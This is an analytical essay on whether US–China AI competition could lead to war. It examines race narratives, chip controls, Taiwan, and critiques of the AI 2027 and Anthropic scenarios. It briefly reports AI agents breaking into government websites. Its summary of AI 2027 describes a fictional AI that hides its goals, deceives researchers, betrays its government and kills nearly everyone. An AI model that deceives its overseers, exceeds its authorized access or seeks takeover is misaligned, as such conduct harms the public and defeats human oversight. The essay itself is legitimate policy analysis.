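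### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Xi warned in June 2026 that people could lose control of AI, and a month later he called on countries to cooperate to prevent it. But his government rejects calls to slow development. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an American effort to "assert its technological dominance."

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one such proposal. He wanted the United States and its partners to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible, so that they would have time to slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. The objection is understandable, because Amodei's plan would have kept China in second place. China's refusal suggests that it would accept a slowdown only if the United States gave up a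 comparable advantage, but it does not show that China wants to reach superintelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese companies are concentrating on putting cheap, good-enough AI into wide use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. China's spending on AI infrastructure is a fraction of America's.

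Graylin's best evidence that Beijing is not in a desperate race is that it requires its companies to get approval before they buy H200 chips. A government in such a race would want its laboratories to have the best chips available. However, Beijing might accept slower progress now to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off, which would put it in a stronger position for a longer race.

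Wide use of AI also doesn't rule out an attempt to build superintelligence, because the same models can serve customers and support more advanced research. At a company conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Graylin accepts that the Chinese state can direct private companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. A secret government project would also not appear in figures on chatbot users. The public evidence counts against an all-out national effort, but it shows much less about what individual companies hope to build or what Beijing would do if one of them came close to superintelligence.

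If China is not racing, American leaders who assume that it is could persuade it to start.

### How large is the gap?

In the spring of 2026, Graylin put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. He gives no method for either figure, and he was arguing against broad export controls, so he had reason to emphasize how little they had achieved. The estimate doesn't cover models released since then. Bessent, who defends the controls, emphasizes the gap in chips, which he puts at many years. Both could be right, because a company can train a competitive model on inferior chips if it has enough of them or uses them efficiently.

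Graylin also reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. By his account, Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones. Many customers may therefore have chosen them for their price, even if they were less capable.

A gap measured in months usually means the time a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American model on some set of tests. Several things can make such a figure misleading:

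- Companies may keep their best models private, so a comparison of public models can miss the real leader.
- A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. It may catch up quickly that way and still be unable to take the lead.
- If progress speeds up, the same delay represents a larger difference. With AI research moving ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

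A lead in models also has to last long enough for the armed forces to use it. Graylin says that approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the United States used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old, to plan recent operations against Iran. If those reports are right, an American lead of two or three months would have had little effect on the battlefield. The military could skip some testing in an emergency, but it would then be relying on an unproven system when a mistake could do the most harm.

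A small gap weakens the case for a preventive attack by either side, because the leader has no monopoly to preserve and the other side can still catch up. But if AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, as Aschenbrenner believes, even a lead of a few months might become decisive. The measurements available in 2026 cannot settle whether he is right, because they cover a period when people still directed most AI research.

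### Taiwan and its chip factories

The United States and China could fight over Taiwan even if AI stopped improving. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Washington to handle Taiwan properly and avoid "major disruptions" to relations, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). In the same report, Trump replies that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. China wants him to go further and oppose it, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24 explains in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

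Trump has also said that only he knows whether the United States would defend Taiwan. That uncertainty may discourage both a Chinese invasion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence, but it also allows the kind of mistake in Fearon's model. China might attack because it wrongly expected the United States to stay out.

AI makes Taiwan more valuable because its factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs. A war would probably stop production and hurt China's economy along with everyone else's, which could discourage an invasion. Teams playing China in the game Intelligence Rising sometimes benefited from capturing the factories, but the real factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so China might be unable to run them.

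Export controls may be weakening that restraint. If China cannot buy the best Taiwanese-made chips, it loses less when production stops, and it will lose even less as its own chip industry improves. A long interruption would hurt the United States more than China unless the United States had enough factories elsewhere. None of this gives Beijing a sufficient reason to invade, but if China already had other reasons to consider war, it could make the war seem less damaging.

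### Cyber operations and accidents

Governments already break into each other's computers without going to war. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruptive attacks in a future crisis. China denied the accusation. The United States responded with warnings, sanctions and efforts to remove the hackers.

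AI could make this rivalry harder to manage by causing incidents that nobody ordered. Veja reports that AI agents from OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites in 2026. If agents from an American company had done the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunction could look like a coordinated attack, and that the speed of the systems could leave officials little time to find out what had happened.

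Xiao suggests the two countries discuss AI terminology, jointly practice responding to failures, and set up ways to communicate about incidents when nobody knows who is responsible. The channel announced in September could be used for the last of these. But it would be less useful if Washington had ordered the attack, and Beijing might reasonably doubt an American claim that an AI had acted alone. The company's logs could support the claim, but the government might not want to share them.

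### How smaller wars could draw in both countries

Great powers sometimes enter wars that began between other countries or inside one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how AI could make this more likely. It counts civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers support opposing sides) and wars that involve only one great power as "non-great-power conflict." The paper considers whether such wars might matter at least roughly a tenth as much to catastrophic risk as direct conflict between great powers, but it makes no numerical comparison because it does not estimate the risk from great-power conflict.

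Their model of direct escalation multiplies four things:

*number of smaller conflicts × share that draw in opposing great powers × share of those that escalate × share in which attempts to calm the crisis fail*

Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, 5 percent draw in opposing great powers, 10 percent of those escalate dangerously, and attempts to calm the crisis fail 1 percent of the time. The result is 0.003 great-power wars a year, or about a 3 percent chance of at least one in a decade. If AI raised the failure rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, the chance over a decade would be almost 9 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real failure rate is especially hard to estimate because so few such crises have occurred.

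Kempkey and colleagues found no escalation of this kind in the Cold War. They attribute this to direct communication, hours to make decisions, a shared understanding of nuclear limits, and the distance between great powers and the forces they supported. That distance let a government blame its proxy for an attack and avoid having to defend it. Automated weapons and faster decisions might remove some of these protections, although AI could also help governments verify what had happened.

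The Cold War record looks worse if China counts as a great power. A war between the two Korean governments drew in American and then Chinese troops, who fought each other from 1950 to 1953. The United States and China limited the war to the peninsula and its surroundings, but China did not yet have nuclear weapons.

The researchers see current risks in the South China Sea, in Sudan, where six outside states are involved, and between India and Pakistan, which rival great powers now back. Smaller wars could also damage relations indirectly, because disinformation might make each government less willing to believe the other in a crisis, and countries that change patrons might cause new disputes. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946.

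Armies can also test AI weapons in battle and learn from one another. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Successful tests could speed up an arms race, but the effect on the risk of war depends partly on whether the new weapons help attackers more than defenders. The paper's judgments that AI is "likely" to make matters worse are only about the direction of the effect, which might be small.

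### Why restraint so far is weak evidence

The argument for preventive war gives no reason to expect an attack while neither country is close to a decisive lead, so peace in 2026 is to be expected whether the argument is right or wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government would attack a rival on the verge of such a lead. If a peaceful year is 98 percent likely when the government would attack in that situation and 99 percent likely when it would not, a year of peace lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 29.8 percent.

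The record does count against the cruder claim that competition over AI alone will soon lead the two countries to fight. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and the meeting went ahead. Beijing could have used the dispute to break off relations, but it chose to keep talking.

That choice depended on circumstances that could change. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump has about two years left in office. Their countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Good relations can also end quickly. In June 1914 British and German negotiators settled a long dispute over the Baghdad Railway, and their countries were at war seven weeks later.

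Leaders' beliefs about AI could change just as fast. Graylin claims that neither government knew much about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025. A more important breakthrough could also surprise them and convince officials who had dismissed superintelligence that their country had only months to respond.

The incident channel could help if one government mistook an accident for an attack, but it would do little if a government correctly believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. None of the agreements announced in 2026 limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

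## Race narratives and two-outcome scenarios, and their critics

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race." It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that the space race had a clear end, when Americans put a flag on the moon, and that the AI contest has no such end.

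The metaphor used for AI competition affects how likely war seems. In a race with one finish line and one winner, coming second may mean losing everything, and a government that believes it is in such a race has a reason to attack before a rival wins.

### What would count as winning?

American officials have used the word "race" for different contests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. They tried to slow China by restricting its chip supply. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected that reasoning. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction," and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

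A race for customers gives China far less reason to fight than a race for AGI. A country that loses export markets still has its army and nuclear weapons, and its companies can try again with the next product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's version of the race is more worrying. He said in military AI "speed wins," and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" between AI and human goals. Armed forces that followed this advice might deploy unreliable weapons, which could cause an accidental clash even if neither side expected a decisive victory.

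Transformer also describes how technology companies promoted the race story to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race have legitimate concerns, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. But officials who heard it mainly from companies seeking money had good reason to check it.

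### Several contests instead of one

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in many areas, and that a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies control about 10 percent. But the best American models are only slightly better than the best Chinese ones at many everyday tasks, and China may do better at spreading cheap AI abroad and putting it into machines and factories. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity," in which each country leads in different areas.

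Kahl and Jim Mitre had earlier divided the competition into five races. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists them:

1. Develop AGI.
2. Adopt AI throughout the economy.
3. Dominate the global market for AI technology.
4. Use AI to strengthen the military and intelligence services.
5. Avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in disaster.

Both countries can succeed in the fifth race, or both can fail. The other four leave room for bargains, because a country that is ahead in one area and behind in another has something to trade. In Fearon's model, states that dispute something they cannot divide can often reach a settlement by adding other issues to the deal. More areas of competition also give the two countries more to quarrel about, but few of those quarrels would threaten either country's survival.

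Jackson describes the race to AGI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries put the technology to use. He expects accidents and misuse to cancel part of the benefit, so the country that wins the sprint may not end up ahead. Suppose one country begins using advanced AI now, gains 10 points of benefit a year and loses 4 to accidents. Another starts two years later, also gains 10 a year, but loses only 2. Eight years after the first country started, each has a total of 48 points, and the second then moves ahead.

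If leaders accepted this argument, they would have less reason to panic when a rival reached AGI first. But the example holds only if the slower country is still free to compete eight years later. If the first country could use its two-year lead to disarm the second, the longer competition would never take place.

Arbel and Tokson argue that such leads rarely last, because knowledge about AI is hard to keep secret. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also learn from published research, hire each other's staff and train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct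 more than 16 million exchanges with its AI.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute these leads to factories, huge investments and practical skills that are difficult to copy. AI depends partly on the same things, since a company that knows how to build a model still needs the chips to train and run it. If AI begins to improve itself, the lead could also grow too quickly for rivals to catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity, along with diminishing returns, to prevent this, though they acknowledge that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages.

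They conclude that a country could win a military AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Anyone who wants to win in that sense is proposing something close to war and should say so.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reaches a similar view by assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists and examining how a state would turn it into power. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and it would sometimes fail. CNAS still warns that the push for AGI could increase the risk of military conflict in several ways. It recommends that the United States prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and hold a practice exercise on whether Washington should step in to block a Chinese AGI project, at what point and by what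 means.

A competition without a finish line can therefore still lead to war. A preventive attack requires only that one government expects a dangerous period of weakness, even if it would catch up a few years later. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that a state might strike if its rival seemed close to a superweapon. How dangerous a period of weakness would be depends more on whether AI can disarm a nuclear power than on whether the competition ever ends.

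### AI 2027 as a single story

The best-known story of a race to superintelligence is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. The first part describes a single chain of events, including many of the steps that people fear could lead to war.

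| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Beijing begins merging Chinese AI research into one national project. Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The US president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. |
| August 2027 | The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and China's approaches to US diplomats about arms control lead nowhere. |
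| September 2027 | OpenBrain's new system makes a year of progress in AI algorithms every week, but its goals conflict with the company's. |

The story then divides over whether the United States slows down or keeps racing. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), researchers discover that the AI has been deceiving them, and the public is outraged. American decision-makers must choose knowing that the evidence against the AI is uncertain and that China is only months behind.

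In the "race" ending, they keep going. Both countries build up AI-designed weapons, and war seems possible until their AI systems help negotiate a peace deal. The deal is a trick, and the AI later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans replace the deceptive system with safer ones and still keep their lead. The two countries again make a deal, but China's AI secretly betrays its government, which later falls in a bloodless coup.

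Neither ending includes a war between the United States and China, even though by August 2027 the story meets several of the conditions that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70 percent. Both governments think small differences in AI could soon become critical military gaps, and China expects to fall further behind. Yet China holds back long enough for AI systems to arrange a settlement. A story about an arms race can therefore avoid war, but this one relies on superhuman negotiators to do so, and in one ending they are lying to both sides.

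Critics have questioned this restraint. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* agrees with the analyst Jack Wiseman that such scenarios assume leaders will be "extremely cavalier" about the balance of power, when a real government might attack much earlier or insist on negotiations much sooner. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the scenario but considers only the race ending realistic, because the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles."

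### How the authors have defended and corrected it

Kokotajlo and his coauthors describe *AI 2027* as an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation. They admit that this is impossible to do well and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They think it is still worthwhile because telling the whole story reveals questions that a vaguer forecast would miss, and because other people can later check what they got wrong. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

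They also point to Kokotajlo's record. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted broad limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI models that reason step by step. One partly successful forecast is encouraging, but it is better evidence that he understands AI than that he can predict how governments will behave.

The authors have corrected some of the timing since publication. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for AI that can do all the work of a top company's best programmer by a year and a half. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The distinction matters because even the most likely year may have only, say, a 15 percent chance.

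The speed is just as uncertain as the date. In the story, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing people at every task in about a year. The authors thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In Powell's model of bargaining, that difference could determine whether states go to war, because they can more easily renegotiate when power shifts gradually.

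Some of the scenario's political predictions can already be checked. In it, China starts to centralize its AI research in mid-2026, but in the spring of 2026 Transformer reported no concerted effort by Beijing to centralize computing power. The two governments also opened talks on AI in 2026, whereas in the scenario China's overtures fail. These early differences make the scenario's version of the rivalry less likely, but they do not refute it, because its most dangerous events come later.

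By July 2026 the same group was recommending a path that appeared in neither ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, several companies in different countries would develop AI slowly and share everything about their work except the finished models. Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience was unlikely to listen.

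### Why a detailed story feels more likely than it is

Adding a detail to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but can make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

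The part of *AI 2027* that leads to the race ending can be reduced to seven steps:

1. AI takes over the work of programming.
2. This greatly speeds up AI research.
3. China steals a leading American model.
4. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks.
5. A later American system develops its own goals and hides them.
6. Researchers find evidence of the deception.
7. American leaders decide to keep racing.

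The probabilities multiply, as they do for the five premises of the argument for war. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all seven happen is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. Adding an eighth step with the same odds, such as a Chinese attack on a data center, would reduce it to about 17 percent.

The same calculation can also make a danger look too small. The 21 percent is the chance of this exact sequence, not the chance that a race ends badly. If the theft and the retaliation made no difference to the other steps, the chance of the remaining five would be about 33 percent. Other sequences could lead to the same ending. To estimate the risk of war, an analyst would have to add up the chances of all the separate paths to it, including those that nobody has written a compelling story about.

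### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028*, a binary scenario published in May 2026, presents American policymakers with a choice between two opposed futures for the competition. Both assume that transformative AI has arrived by 2028.

| | American lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap between the best models** | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| **American policy** | Tighter chip controls and action against companies that copy American models | Gaps in the controls remain, or Washington loosens them |
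| **Use of AI** | American AI runs most of the world economy | China adopts AI faster and sells cheaper systems abroad |
| **Security** | Better cyber defenses, and an advantage that deters aggression | Chinese hackers have access to critical systems in most countries |

The argument depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models. If Washington stopped these practices, AI that helps build better AI could turn the American advantage in chips into a lasting lead.

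Neither future includes a war. In the first, Anthropic describes the American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and expects it to give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. The paper does not consider whether China might attack to prevent such a lead. Anthropic says the United States has a limited period to secure its advantage. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have the same period to prevent that advantage. An American lead of 12 to 24 months might deter an attack on Taiwan and still give China more reason to sabotage American data centers.

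Near parity has its own dangers. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments would hesitate to regulate. That could make accidents more likely. But neither country would have a large lead for the other to fear, so near parity, which Anthropic wants to avoid, might carry a lower risk of preventive war than the future it recommends.

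### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sharply criticized the paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the paper to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions. The comparison is unfair in places, but several of his objections are strong.

Ding first questions the deadline. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but the 2026 paper gives 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away. The delay alone does not discredit the forecast, because AI has improved quickly in the meantime and a forecast that is off by a year or two can still be roughly right. But a policy that makes sense only if AI transforms the world by 2028 needs better support than a forecast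 that has already been pushed back.

Ding's strongest objection is that armies may take much longer to adopt new AI than Anthropic expects. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years." Ding has studied more than ten technologies with broad uses and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and supply. He thinks AI could also take a decade or more to change national power. If so, American export controls may do more harm than good, because China would have time to build a chip industry that they could not affect.

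Ding recognizes that AI might spread faster if it improved itself, but doubts that organizations could adapt so quickly. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. One reader replied that Ding had not taken the possibility of very rapid progress seriously. The criticism is fair because a small team's problems with one generation of AI may not affect the next. Cyberattacks could also spread faster than electricity did, because they need no new power lines or factories.

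Ding doubts that China would be better than the United States at using AI, even if its models were as good. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. He also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a formal model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can increase or reduce the danger. But that result concerns the number of competitors, so it is weak evidence of how the size of the gap between two of them affects safety.

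Fourth, Ding objects to the choice Anthropic presents between two outcomes, one led by democracies and one in which authoritarian governments shape the rules. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He adds that few AI products are purely American or Chinese. For example, Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

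### What two outcomes leave out

Anthropic avoids some of the mistakes that critics find in the action plan. It warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line," and describes four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability. If either side could lead on each front, there would be 16 combinations, but the paper describes only two.

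The second future in Anthropic's paper is mixed, with American models still slightly better but China ahead in using AI and in selling it to poorer countries. This resembles the divided world that Kahl considers most plausible. Kahl treats it as a long competition in which the United States should work with China on shared risks, while Anthropic presents it as the failure that American policy must prevent. A government that read only Anthropic's paper might see each Chinese success as a step toward defeat.

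Actual policy in 2026 was also mixed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to mainland China but allowed restricted sales of the H200. Neither scenario describes a government that blocks some advanced chips and allows sales of others while holding talks with Beijing about AI risks.

Amodei restated the company's case in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said his main concern was that authoritarian governments might use superior AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He called a ban on chip sales the most efficient way to prevent this. He also said that copying American models could bring China to within a few months of the United States but not put it ahead. His remarks answer a common argument against chip controls, but not Ding's point that armies adopt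 new technology slowly.

The Anthropic CEO's September call for a slowdown kept the chip restrictions, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China," according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is a third possibility, in which the two countries compete for the lead in AI but agree on how fast to develop it. Beijing rejected his plan.

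### Can talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the race story could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders say they are racing for dominance and spend accordingly, Chinese leaders may feel threatened and speed up their own program. Americans then take the Chinese response as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because each government becomes less safe as it tries to protect itself.

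The formal models show when a change in beliefs alone would be enough to start a race. In the stag hunt from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a state should hold back only if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. If race talk lowers China's estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 percent, China starts racing. With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use, the threshold is about 11 percent, so the same talk would not change China's decision. Rhetoric is therefore most dangerous when governments are already close to undecided about whether to race.

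A race narrative can also change the debate inside a country. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai around the time the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety limits. Anthropic's paper had a similar reception. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended tougher measures against China instead of dialogue.

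Race talk could lead to war if governments believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review warns that as companies near AGI, uncertainty about who is ahead could lead Washington or Beijing to consider attacking data centers. If Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might also act against the island when it otherwise would not.

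Transformer traces American fears of an AI race with China to 2017, yet it argues that Beijing is still not racing toward AGI. If talk of a race quickly created one, eight or nine years should have been enough. The effect may be slow, or Chinese leaders may pay more attention to American actions than to American rhetoric. Chip controls are a clearer threat to China than rhetoric is, and milder rhetoric would not remove them.

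Americans did not invent the rivalry. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which was one of the things that alarmed Washington. The two countries would compete over AI even if nobody called it a race. Calling it a race can still make a difference by persuading leaders that only one country can win, which is the belief that could justify an attack.

### When a simple story is useful

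One advantage of a detailed story over a slogan is that people can show where it is wrong. No one can test the claim that America must win the race until someone explains what winning means. *AI 2027* gives dates, amounts of computing power and decisions by named offices, so a critic can object to a particular step. Anyone who doubts that China would hold back in August 2027, for example, can ask what Beijing could attack, whether the attack would work and how Washington would respond.

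Comparing two futures can also help when a government faces a real choice, such as whether to license a certain chip. Anthropic says its scenarios are hypothetical and illustrate how decisions made now could affect 2028. For a fair comparison, the two stories should differ only in the decision and its consequences. Anthropic's first future, however, combines stricter controls with successful enforcement, rapid American adoption of AI and a growing number of allies, so a reader cannot tell how much of the good result comes from the controls, or what would happen if Washington imposed them and China caught up anyway.

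The two endings of *AI 2027* make a better comparison because they share the same history up to a single decision. But its authors wrote the race ending first and added the second to show a more hopeful outcome, which may explain why some readers find the second less believable. The authors also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Ding thought sketching several futures more likely than Anthropic's two would be useful, but said he would need unlimited time to do it.

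## How scenarios with several branches are built and tested

Branching scenarios describe several futures that split at stated uncertainties or decisions. The best way to build them depends on what a government wants to know. A two-by-two matrix gives officials a few contrasting futures to discuss, and morphological analysis shows which conditions could exist together. An event tree produces a probability for an outcome such as war. Robust decision making helps people choose a policy when they cannot agree on the probabilities.

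### The two-by-two matrix

An analyst picks two important uncertainties, gives each one two possible outcomes and combines the outcomes to get four futures. For war over AI, the uncertainties might be whether one country gains a large lead and whether Washington and Beijing can still talk to each other in a crisis.

| | The governments can talk | The governments cannot talk |
|---|---|---|
| **One country has a large lead** | The leader offers guarantees, and its rival must decide whether to believe them | The rival has to guess what the leader intends and may attack |
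| **Neither has a large lead** | A long competition with some shared rules | Accidents and disputes over Taiwan are harder to contain |

The oil company Shell tried this method in France in 1970. Its planners did not know how much natural gas would be available or whether the French government would open the oil market, so they drew up four scenarios. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, concludes that the exercise did little to help anyone decide, because each scenario suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. Wack, who went on to run Shell's scenario work, thought many companies made the same mistake.

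The AI matrix above has this weakness too, since officials probably already knew that a large lead and broken communications are a dangerous combination. The choice of axes is also arbitrary. Replacing communications with the speed of AI progress would produce four quite different futures. The two questions may not be independent either, because a government that fears its rival's lead may stop talking to that rival. Some boxes could then be much more likely than others, although the matrix gives them all equal space.

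Wack's remedy was to study which parts of the future were already settled. He compares these "predetermined elements" to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which will cause floods downstream on predictable days. Shell's planners looked at oil exporters one by one and saw that Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend the money it would earn by pumping as much as the world was expected to want, while Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the oil. No country had both plenty of oil and a reason to pump it that fast, so the industry's forecasts of cheap, growing supplies were almost certainly wrong.

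Some of the future of AI competition is settled, at least for a few years. Chip factories and submarines take years to build, so the number in service three years from now depends mostly on what is already under construction. Both countries will almost certainly still have nuclear weapons. Algorithms and leaders' intentions can change much faster, so an analyst would do better to build the branches around those.

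Shell's planners also tested the future that managers were hoping for by listing everything it required. They called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario:

- Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once. The chance was about 30 percent in each region, so if there were four regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be less than 1 percent.
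- Producing countries would have to use up their oil as fast as consumers wanted.
- There could be no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to deal with them.

Katzke and Futerman applied a similar test to the idea that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war.

### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at Caltech, developed morphological analysis to deal with many uncertainties at once. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, explains the method with a study of what Sweden should do with its bomb shelters after the Cold War:

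1. The group lists the factors that matter and the conditions that each factor could take.
2. It forms every possible combination with one condition from each factor.
3. It checks the conditions in pairs and discards any combination that contains two conditions that cannot exist together.
4. It studies the combinations that remain.

A simplified version of the Swedish study had six factors with three or four conditions each, which gave 2,304 combinations. The full version had ten factors and more than 500,000 combinations, far too many to examine one by one. Checking pairs of conditions is much quicker, because the simplified version has only 201 pairs and ruling out any one of them removes at least 144 combinations. One pair was ruled out because Sweden could not give everyone a shelter of the same quality and also give some regions priority. In a 2022 overview of the method, also called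 *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey writes that these checks can remove 90 or even 99 percent of the combinations.

People may reject a combination of two conditions because the conditions contradict each other by definition, because experience suggests that they are very unlikely to occur together, or because the combination seems unacceptable. Ritchey advises leaving the last kind of judgment until later, so that people find out what is possible before deciding what they want. Otherwise, an analyst who considers nuclear war unthinkable might strike it out as impossible.

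The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method to build AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gave 512 combinations. They judged pairs and triplets of answers, discarded many combinations and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

One of their rules was that the United States and China would not enter an escalating race for AI supremacy unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. The rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also excludes a future worth considering, in which governments race because they wrongly believe a breakthrough is near. Mueller and Aguirre both think such beliefs could be enough to cause a conflict.

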